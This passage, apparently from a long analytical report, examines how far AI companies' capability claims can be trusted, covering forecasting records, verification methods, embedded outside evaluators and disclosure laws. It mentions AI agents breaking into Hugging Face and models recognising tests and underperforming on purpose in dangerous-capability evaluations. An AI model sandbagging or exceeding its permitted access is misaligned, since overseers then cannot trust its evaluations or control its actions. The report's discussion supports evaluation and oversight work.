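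Another finding points more clearly towards distrust. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy* (1993), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. He asked 103 students to imagine a nuclear power plant in their community and rate how strongly each of 45 news events would raise or lower their trust in its managers. The students had to treat each event as though it were the only one, according to the survey's archive record, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (Slovic, 1998). Bad news had a much stronger effect than good news. The only good news with a substantial effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had the legal power to shut the plant down.

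Later surveys found the same asymmetry, but also that people's existing views mattered. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) questioned 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and found that negative events affected trust more than positive ones. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) describes two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which both the type of news and people's initial trust made a difference.

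It is reasonable for a false claim to lower trust more than a true one raises it, provided that true claims can eventually restore it. Suppose a reliable company's claims are true 95% of the time and an unreliable one's 60% of the time. A claim is then about 1.6 times as likely to be true if it comes from the reliable company (0.95/0.60), but 8 times as likely to be false if it comes from the unreliable one (0.40/0.05). A reader who does not know which kind of company is speaking would need about five true claims to make up for one false claim.

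*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants on government services such as the allocation of benefits. People generalised more broadly from an AI system's failure than from a human's. The researchers' preferred explanation is that people see AI systems as a more uniform group than human beings. If so, a chatbot's mistake may make people doubt a protein-prediction program that works quite differently.

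Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) reproduces the abstract of another study of AI, in which participants in laboratory experiments expected AI to find the same tasks difficult as people do. They therefore underestimated an AI system when it failed at something easy for humans, and overestimated it when it succeeded at something hard. Both studies show that people overgeneralise from individual results, but neither tested how people react to company announcements.

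### What scientists do after a retraction

Retracted scientific papers are a closer parallel to walk-backs, and citations give a rough measure of how far the damage spreads. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) compared 45,039 earlier papers by 1,737 authors, who each had a single retraction, with papers in the same fields that had previously attracted citations at the same rate. When someone other than the authors had reported the error, the earlier papers lost an average of 6.9% of their citations a year, and 12.5% after five years or more. When the authors had reported it themselves, there was no significant loss.

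Lu and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported errors may simply be more innocent. Still, the contrast is useful for judging AI companies. Weil and Bubeck deleted their posts about the Erdős problems after Bloom objected, whereas OpenAI published its own estimate that about 30% of the tasks in a benchmark it had recommended were broken. A reader who loses the same amount of trust over both walk-backs would penalise self-reported errors more than scientists seem to.

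Retractions also reduce citations to related work by people who did nothing wrong. Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014), in *Retractions*, examined 1,104 retractions and about 60,000 related articles in biomedicine. The related articles lost about 6% of their citations, roughly a tenth of the loss for the retracted papers themselves. They saw no broad decline when the cause was plagiarism or a publisher's error, which left the findings intact. Scientists cited related work slightly less and took account of what had gone wrong, which is much closer to judging claims by type than to ignoring a whole field.

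Even this small discount may have been too large. Related articles lost more citations after fraud than after an honest mistake, even when the retracted papers were equally worthless. Scientists in industry, who probably care less about academic status, reacted much less than academics did. Azoulay and colleagues take this as a sign that some academics avoided the field to protect their reputations. In the 2012 version of *Retractions*, however, they accepted that scientists might also have been learning about real weaknesses in those fields. In *The Career Effects of Scandal*, Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2015) found that citations to a scientist's other articles fell by 10% after a retraction. They thought this was consistent with readers reasonably inferring that the work had been mediocre all along.

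### How the sceptics' forecasts turned out

Sceptics are hard to grade unless they say what AI will not do by a particular date. Gary Marcus predicted that, in 2025, no single system would solve more than four of the tasks he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had set for a bet. Taylor marked this correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, judging that AI could perhaps manage the reading-comprehension task but not any four. Marcus also predicted that domestic robots would be "all demo and very little product" in 2026.

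A less definite prediction, by the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport, did worse. Two weeks after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, Newport argued in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that making models larger had stopped producing big gains, so companies had turned to refining existing models for particular tasks. He expected incremental improvements rather than further leaps. But within a year, public models went from falling short of a bronze medal at the mathematics olympiad to earning full or nearly full marks. Newport was writing about general usefulness, which mathematics measures poorly, but this change is hard to call incremental.

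Many experts who aren't known as critics have also underestimated AI progress. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a late 2025 survey in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI scientists, economists and others to predict the best scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, reaching the 2030 forecast about five years early.

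The miss is less dramatic than it sounds. A commenter on the institute's post pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. With so few, a 95% confidence interval for the model's underlying success rate runs from about 15% to 58%. Earlier models had each solved at most one problem, but together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. The experts still underestimated the result, and the Forecasting Research Institute cites its earlier finding that experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

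The median expert on the same panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). If the chance were the same every year, it would be about 6% a year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, which Lean accepts, in September 2026. Together with the benchmark results, this suggests that the typical expert was too cautious about technical progress, though one unlikely event can't prove a probability wrong.

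### How the enthusiasts' forecasts turned out

Enthusiasts made a similar error in the other direction. In 2024 Aidan McLau, who often posts predictions about AI, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025, but none did. Dario Amodei predicted in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which Taylor marked as false. Elon Musk predicted that AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year, which Taylor marked as mostly false.

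Taylor graded predictions about 2025 and found that most overestimated AI. She warns that the sample is biased, because people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect the most from it. A list of famous failed predictions is therefore a poor guide to enthusiasts in general, just as a list of famous walk-backs is a poor guide to announcements.

Some of the boldest predictions have not yet reached their deadlines. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected systems matching Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from Redwood Research, an AI safety group that takes such possibilities seriously, put the chance at about 6%. The author gave the company some credit for making predictions at all but wished they were more precise.

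The most detailed enthusiastic forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, though each added detail makes a story less likely to come true. Its timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing.

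Early in 2026, the group behind the scenario graded its own forecasts. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year's worth of progress in the story took about 18 months. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, but seven of those concern computing power, so the group preferred to average by category. It also found an error in one graph from the original forecast. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI could complete was at 66% of the pace on that graph, but at 104% of the pace the underlying model should have shown.

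The writers judged that most of their qualitative predictions were on pace, including the arrival of impressive but unreliable AI agents. These grades are easier to dispute because the writers graded their own predictions. But they did revise their expected dates, moving them later during 2025 and then slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

A larger group of enthusiasts did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses predictions from 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The table below compares some of their median forecasts with those of the expert panel and the *AI 2027* writers.

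| Measure | Forecaster | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | Expert panel | 14% | At least 33% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 421 forecasters | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks), end of 2025 | 421 forecasters | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks), end of 2025 | 421 forecasters | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |
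| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 421 forecasters | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | 421 forecasters | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem, end of 2025 | 421 forecasters | 2% | About 0.6% |

The 421 forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI's later audit suggests that faulty problems kept models from honestly scoring above about 84%. Their other benchmark forecasts were accurate or too low. They were worse at predicting effects outside the lab, underestimating revenue by almost half and overestimating public concern.

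Cautious experts tended to underestimate AI benchmark scores, while company leaders tended to predict sweeping changes, such as AI that outthinks everyone, too early. Neither record supports a simple rule, but a reader who discounted both the low benchmark forecasts and the grand predictions would have done fairly well.

### The best case for broad distrust

The sceptics' best argument is that even a long series of accurate announcements might give a misleading picture of AI as a whole. AI companies need billions of dollars from investors, which gives them a strong reason to make each model look impressive. They also choose which results to publish, as Meta did with its 27 chatbot variants. This argument doesn't depend on a few memorable failures.

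There is also a gap between AI's performance in demonstrations and its effect on the economy. In September 2026 MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* described a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI had raised software developers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads had not risen to match. If companies' claims about coding held up fully, one might expect more finished software that people wanted.

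An earlier METR trial found an even wider gap. METR randomly allowed or forbade early-2025 AI tools on tasks by experienced open-source programmers, and the tasks took longer with the tools. AI Futures Project notes that in a more recent survey, the median respondent among Anthropic's technical staff said AI had doubled their coding output. Both findings could be right because the two groups used different tools in different settings, but a survey of a company's own employees is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

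*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI's transformative effects will take decades. After a method is invented, people must still build useful products with it, and organisations must change how they work. Factories had electric motors long before electricity did much for their productivity, partly because owners had to redesign the buildings around the motors.

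If adoption takes decades even when a technology works, there is good reason to doubt forecasts of rapid economic change, but slow change is also weak evidence that the technology doesn't work. Suppose the chance of seeing no economic effect after one year is 80% if a system can do a job and 95% if it can't. Seeing no effect should then lower a 50% belief in the system only to 46%. After ten years, the chance of no effect might be just 10% for a system that works and still 95% for one that doesn't, in which case seeing no effect should lower the same 50% belief to about 10%.

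The objection is stronger when the claim is about an economic effect. Newport quotes Amodei's 2025 warning that half of entry-level white-collar jobs might disappear within one to five years. If those jobs still exist in 2030, the prediction will have been wrong, however well models score on benchmarks. Likewise, a company that sells a program as a software engineer is claiming that it can do a whole job, so a customer can fairly object that it finishes only 3 of 20 tasks.

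Some effects have been fast. Epoch AI estimates that the three companies' annualised revenue grew from about $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion in 2025. That was far faster than even very bullish forecasters expected. Revenue measures what customers were willing to pay rather than what they gained, particularly if companies sell some of their services below cost. Still, the growth is some evidence against the view that AI has improved only on tests.

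### Doubting a result and doubting its importance

Critics of an announcement may doubt that the system did what its developers say, or accept that it did and doubt that it matters much. Carl Brown doubted the result when he examined Devin's video, and chemists disputed the A-Lab's claim to have made new compounds. Marcus and Ernest Davis accepted OpenAI's olympiad proofs and questioned only what the proofs showed about AI in general.

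The prominent critics of AI progress mostly doubt its importance. Newport granted that newer models did better on benchmarks and quoted Marcus's remark that companies were not finding them much more useful. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption could hold even if AI systems are very capable. The Fields medallists who objected to AI companies' goals after the Navier–Stokes announcement did not argue that the proof was wrong.

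Readers can easily lose this distinction when they turn a critic's opinion into a general rule. Someone who hears Marcus dismiss a result and concludes that the company made it up has gone further than Marcus did. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a correct proof as evidence for the company's forecasts about medicine. Doubts about importance are also harder to settle, because a good check can establish within days that a proof is correct, but mathematicians may need years to find out what it is useful for.

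## Which checks would make an announcement credible when it is made?

No single check covers a whole announcement, because some parts can be true while others are false. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not who thought of it. Results from a contest like CASP can confirm a system's score without showing whether customers will get the same system. The table lists the most direct check for each part of a claim.

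| Part of the claim | Best check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Score | A held-out test that outsiders own and run | Questions leak, the sample is small or the scoring is faulty |
| Correctness of a proof | Lean, plus a specialist who reads the formal statement | The specialist misses a mismatch with the claim |
| Test conditions | A protocol registered before the run | The company rehearses in private first |
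| Human help | Complete published logs, or an outside observer | The logs leave out earlier work |
| Novelty | A literature review by specialists | Nobody can search unpublished work |
| Availability | Public access to the version that earned the result | The company later changes or withdraws it |
| Importance | Use by people outside the company | The answer takes years |

A company can have several of these checks ready the day it makes an announcement. OpenAI says in its post on external testing that it has given outsiders early copies of its models since GPT-4, and that the tests of GPT-5 included METR's time-horizon evaluation. METR dated its GPT-5 report 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model.

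### Tests that outsiders own

The most direct way to protect a score from contamination is for an outside body to write the questions, keep the answers and run the test. OpenAI owned much of FrontierMath, so readers had to rely on its promise not to train on the problems. Even if an outside body owns every question, it usually has to send them to the model through the company's servers, where the company could keep a copy. The outside body can ask for a contract that forbids this, or take the more expensive option of writing new questions after each test.

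Public questions also get into training data without anyone cheating. Anthropic measured this while testing whether its models could find 21 known software bugs, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026). The researchers asked each model about the bugs without showing it the code. Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the eleven disclosed after that. Sonnet 5 answered that it recalled three, but it gave the same answer about as often for bugs the researchers had made up, which showed that it was guessing.

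The best model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found 15 of the 21 bugs (71%) when it could read the code. It found five of the nine bugs (56%) that no model had recognised. Leaked answers would produce a gap like that, but nine bugs are too few to measure it well, and the recognised bugs may also have been easier to find.

Small samples are a common problem with private tests, because experts have to write every question. Suppose a model solves 40 of 50 problems, a score of 80%. If the problems are a random sample of the kind the company is making claims about, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the error due to chance, is:

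√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057, or about 5.7 percentage points

If a model solves 40 of 50 problems, the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from about 69% to 91%. If a rival gets a similar score on 50 different problems, the standard error of the difference is about 8 points, so even an 8-point lead could easily be luck. Giving both models the same problems usually makes the comparison more precise, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Testers need four times as many problems to halve the standard error of a single score. Running the model again on the same 50 problems reduces the error from randomness in its answers, but not the error from the choice of problems.

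A model may also recognise a test and behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason why testing only the finished model is not enough. This problem matters less for some capability claims than for safety claims, because recognising a test will not help a model write a correct proof but could lead it to do badly on purpose when tested for dangerous abilities.

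### Fixing the rules and the answers in advance

A registered protocol is a plan that a company files with an outsider, or publishes with a date, before it runs a test. Medical researchers register clinical trials so that nobody can pick the most flattering outcome afterward. For an AI test, the plan should name the model version, the problems, the harness, the number of attempts, the compute limit and the scoring rule. It should also commit the company to publishing the result, good or bad.

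Such a plan would have made o3's FrontierMath score and Llama 4's chatbot rating easier to interpret. Registering a rule for handling cheating would have stopped anyone from choosing one to suit the result, though it would not have shown which of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol was right.

A company can get around preregistration by running the test privately first and registering the plan only if it likes the score, or by registering ten plans and mentioning only one. The register therefore has to be public, and the outsiders should withhold the test questions until the plan is registered.

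Companies can also commit to an answer before revealing it by publishing its cryptographic hash. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 64-character string. The same file always produces the same string, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file that produces the same string. A company that has solved a problem can therefore post the string today and the solution next month, and anyone can hash the solution to check that it hasn't changed.

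A reader can work out a short answer such as "yes" or "no" by hashing both words and seeing which result matches the posted string. To prevent this, the company should add a long random number to the file before hashing it, and reveal that number along with the answer. It could still cheat by posting hashes of a hundred different answers and revealing only the right one, so it should announce at the start how many hashes it is posting and later reveal all the answers.

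A publicly posted hash proves that a file existed by a certain date, but not who or what wrote it. That is still useful in arguments about priority. In the enzyme dispute, if Mestre had posted a hash of his draft when he wrote it, he could have proved the date without revealing the discovery. Evaluators can also post a hash of their questions to show that they did not swap any after seeing the answers.

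### Testing the same model

An outside test can confirm a score only if it uses the same version of the model that produced the score. In a survey response to the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 (copies saved during development) as well as the final candidates for launch. Access to both is useful because the o3 released to customers was not the version used for the FrontierMath announcement.

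A company can identify a model version by publishing a hash of its weights, the numbers the model learns in training. But an outsider who uses the model over the internet never sees the weights, so they have to trust that the company is running the version it named.

Attested computation is meant to replace that trust. Some processors contain a secret key that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The processor hashes the software and data in a sealed part of its memory and signs the hashes with that key. An outsider can check the signature with the manufacturer. This could in principle prove that a particular model, in a particular harness, produced a particular score on an evaluator's questions, without either side showing its files to the other.

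Nvidia already sells chips with this feature, and cloud companies rent them out. But AI announcements don't normally include attested benchmark scores, and a large model runs on many chips at once, which makes the system harder to secure. Academic researchers have also extracted signing keys from such systems by tampering with the hardware, and an AI company could do the same in its own data centre. For now, attestation would be most convincing on machines that a third party controls. It can't detect contamination or show that a company ran the test 20 times and published the best run.

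### Who does the checking

ARC Prize and Epoch AI run models on benchmarks they maintain, so they are well placed to check a score. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body and doesn't need the companies' money, but it needs their cooperation to test unreleased models. AVERI, a nonprofit that Miles Brundage founded, works on standards for auditing AI companies and doesn't test models itself.

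METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, according to METR's *Featured Research*, but companies give it free access to their models. The page lists 15 evaluations of particular models and labels 12 of them as partnerships with companies. The other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. METR can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer agrees.

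Companies also control much of what METR can publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, they shared their most capable internal models and the unedited text of the models' reasoning, then approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR reviewed part of a risk report written by Anthropic in August, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

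Outside reviews can find real faults under such terms. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but did not think Anthropic's evidence established it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

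METR was similarly mixed about the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### What the embedded evaluators have delivered

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged "employee-like access".

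Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR such access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models.

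| Evaluator | Company | What it can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Most of what the company's risk assessors can see | No veto over findings on risk; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, over four months | Redactions; claims from staff interviews need OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
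| Transluce | OpenAI | A handful of models and selected safety tests, over six weeks | Redactions; nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |

OpenAI's programme is narrower than Altman's pledge. Transluce acknowledges in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

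Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators and the questions they will study, but says OpenAI appears to be retreating from Altman's commitment. By early December, Anthropic had given one evaluator most of the promised access, while OpenAI's assessors were just starting. Transluce's six weeks were due to begin that month.

The fullest recent inside assessment came from an earlier agreement, under which METR studied Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to unreleased models' results and interviews with staff. METR estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In informal polls, employees had said they were about 12 times as productive with the latest internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed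 up its own development?* Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR considered those answers very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same amount. An announcement that quoted only the polls would have given readers a very different impression.

However, readers can't fully check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. Both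 reasons are plausible, but the public still has to take METR's word for much of the result.

### Money, time and independence

Some evaluators have closer commercial ties to the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation work, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but it still has a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

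Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz compared the arrangement to contract work. Transluce is taking no payment, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. Refusing payment only partly protects an evaluator's independence if the company can choose who does the evaluation and what they see.

Evaluators may also have too little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they used AI agents for much of the analysis. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that the agents' reports were often wrong or overconfident.

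Delays in publication are harder to judge. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense if the finding would help an attacker, but much less sense if the finding is that a score was inflated, because customers may buy the product before the correction is published.

These embedded programmes will mostly examine safety. None of OpenAI's four assessors has been publicly assigned to check the company's headline scores, though someone with access to the training and test records could fairly easily count the attempts made to reach a score.

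### From a press post to a verified claim

Suppose a company posts that its new model "autonomously solves 80% of expert chemistry problems", has found a way to make a cancer drug that "eluded chemists for decades", and is "available today". This example is invented, but each of its flaws resembles one in a real announcement.

The first thing to check is the score. The company's staff chose the 50 problems, and the standard error of 5.7 points accounts for chance but not for a favourable choice of problems. An outside laboratory therefore writes 200 new ones. Before seeing them, the company registers a protocol and publishes a hash of the model's weights. The laboratory runs the model on its own machines and gets 58% with one attempt per problem and 77% with the best of four. The company's logs show that it had also allowed four attempts. Its 80% was about right, but the post should have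 said that the model had four attempts at each problem.

The same logs cast doubt on "autonomously", because they show that the model had expert help. Staff picked the drug, rejected two dangerous recipes and told the model to try again. The third recipe works when independent chemists follow it. Three specialists then search papers and patents. They find the last two steps in an old patent for a related compound but can't find the full recipe anywhere, so it is new as far as they know.

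Finally, the laboratory tests the version on sale. Its weights have a different hash, and it solves 49% of the problems with one attempt at each. Nobody knows yet whether the recipe matters, because no manufacturer has compared its cost with the existing method's.

The company can now make a claim that its evidence supports. Its internal model solved 58% of 200 unseen problems with one attempt at each (standard error 3.5 points), and 77% when the best of four attempts counted. With guidance from chemists, it also proposed a recipe for the drug that worked and that specialists could not find in the literature. Customers can use a weaker model, which solved 49%. If the company had given the laboratory and the specialists early access, it could have published this claim on the first day.

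## What do companies disclose about their claims, and what does the law require?

AI companies publish their scores freely but seldom publish what an outsider would need to check them. Laws against false advertising and securities fraud can punish some overclaims after they are made. The newer laws on the most powerful AI models mainly address safety and would have applied to almost none of the overclaims described so far.

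### What companies publish

The broadest measure of disclosure is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they had made public. The average score was about 41, with IBM at 95 and both xAI and the image company Midjourney at 14. The Brazilian magazine Exame was still reporting these results in October 2026 (*Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*).

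The previous year's average was 58, but the drop is hard to interpret because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same and the researchers made some questions stricter. Some disclosure did decline. In 2024, for instance, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report on themselves, down from 74%.

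Four of the questions bear directly on capability claims:

| What the company discloses | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, published when it releases the model | 12 |
| The abilities it specifically trained the model for | 7 |
| Code and prompts that let outsiders repeat the tests | 2 |
| How much the training data overlaps with the test questions | 0 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each earned only the first of these four points. The last row concerns contamination, which outsiders can rarely measure. Even companies that let anyone download their models usually keep the training data private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with a full account of its data.

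A second study, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), looked at individual scores, collecting about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to run the test again, such as the maximum length of an answer. In the 180 cases where both the developer and an outsider had reported a score for the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none. Software gathered much of this data and may have missed settings that a company mentioned only in a long report, so the true gaps could be smaller.

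Reuel and colleagues also compared scores that more than one organisation had reported. In 94 of 181 comparisons, the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold.

### A standard for reporting tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Companies describe these tests in model cards or system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Under STREAM, a report should give a sample question, the number of questions, the grading method, the exact version of the model, the number of runs and the margin of error. It should also explain how the testers got the best performance out of the model, compare the model with human experts, and state what evidence would overturn the company's conclusion.

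Most of these items would also suit ordinary capability claims. Reporting the model version and the method would have prevented much of the confusion over o3's FrontierMath score. The checklist would have been less useful for the Erdős claims, because it has no item on whether a result is new.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were met, wholly or partly, by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report included a sample question or a concrete description of what would prove its conclusions wrong. The companies could still copy good practices from one another. For example, Google's report gave margins of error for a virology test but left out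 the human scores, while the other two did the reverse.

Poor reporting can also make a model look weaker than it is. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, so the new model appeared no better. OpenAI had used an easy version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, required models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but readers of the report would have underestimated how much o3 had improved at a potentially dangerous skill.

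### What mathematicians have asked for

Mathematicians care more about credit and explanation, which STREAM does not cover. In June 2026 a working group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed. It asks mathematicians to list their AI tools and computing resources in every paper, to find and credit the earlier work behind a result, and to take full responsibility for errors. It says professional bodies should insist on peer-reviewed publication, and might also require outside review before submission or a human explanation of the main arguments. It advises policymakers "Don't believe the hype", because companies have a commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do.

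The working group wants companies that collaborate with mathematicians to meet the same standards, but concedes that mathematicians have no recognised say in corporate decisions. One of its members, Jim Portegies of Eindhoven University of Technology, told Scientific American that commercial interest often leads people to "retreat behind closed doors" when AI produces a proof.

Outside review before publication might well have caught the mismatch between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript and its Lean code. Peer review would have done little to increase confidence that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct, but referees could have asked for the explanation it lacks.

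In their statement of 11 September, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, the Fields medallists argued that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding (quoted in The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*). They also complained that companies often rush out solutions without properly explaining them, identifying the new ideas or citing relevant earlier work (Point.md, *Cei mai importanți matematicieni din lume au declarat că IA reprezintă*). They worried that a faster stream of claims, true and false, will be harder to check (Crónica, *Élite matemática mundial alerta choque entre la IA y los objetivos*, 2026). They accepted that AI can speed up research, and called for urgent discussion but not for any particular disclosure rule, so a company could agree with the whole statement while changing very little.

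*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that more than 7,000 people had signed the statement by 18 September, and also includes objections. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, wrote there that ideas of proof and understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already accept the classification of finite simple groups, for example, although its proof fills thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. This is a fair reply to anyone who demands that every proof be easy to follow, but it doesn't answer the complaint about missing citations, which a company could fix by waiting a few weeks.

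The advisory group that OpenAI set up in response can improve how the company presents a result, but it has no say over the pace, and the rush was one of the medallists' main complaints. OpenAI gave the physicists who examined its Yang–Mills proof clearer authority by letting them decide what to publish.

### Laws against false claims

American advertising law already covers claims about AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. A company must also have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. These rules usually don't apply to vague boasts such as "the most capable model".

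The FTC's case against Workado closely resembles a benchmark dispute. Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the company had built the tool for academic writing, and independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general text, close to chance. In 2025 Workado accepted an order that barred it from making such claims without reliable evidence and required it to notify customers, but imposed no fine. In another FTC case, DoNotPay, which had sold "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer, agreed to pay $193,000.

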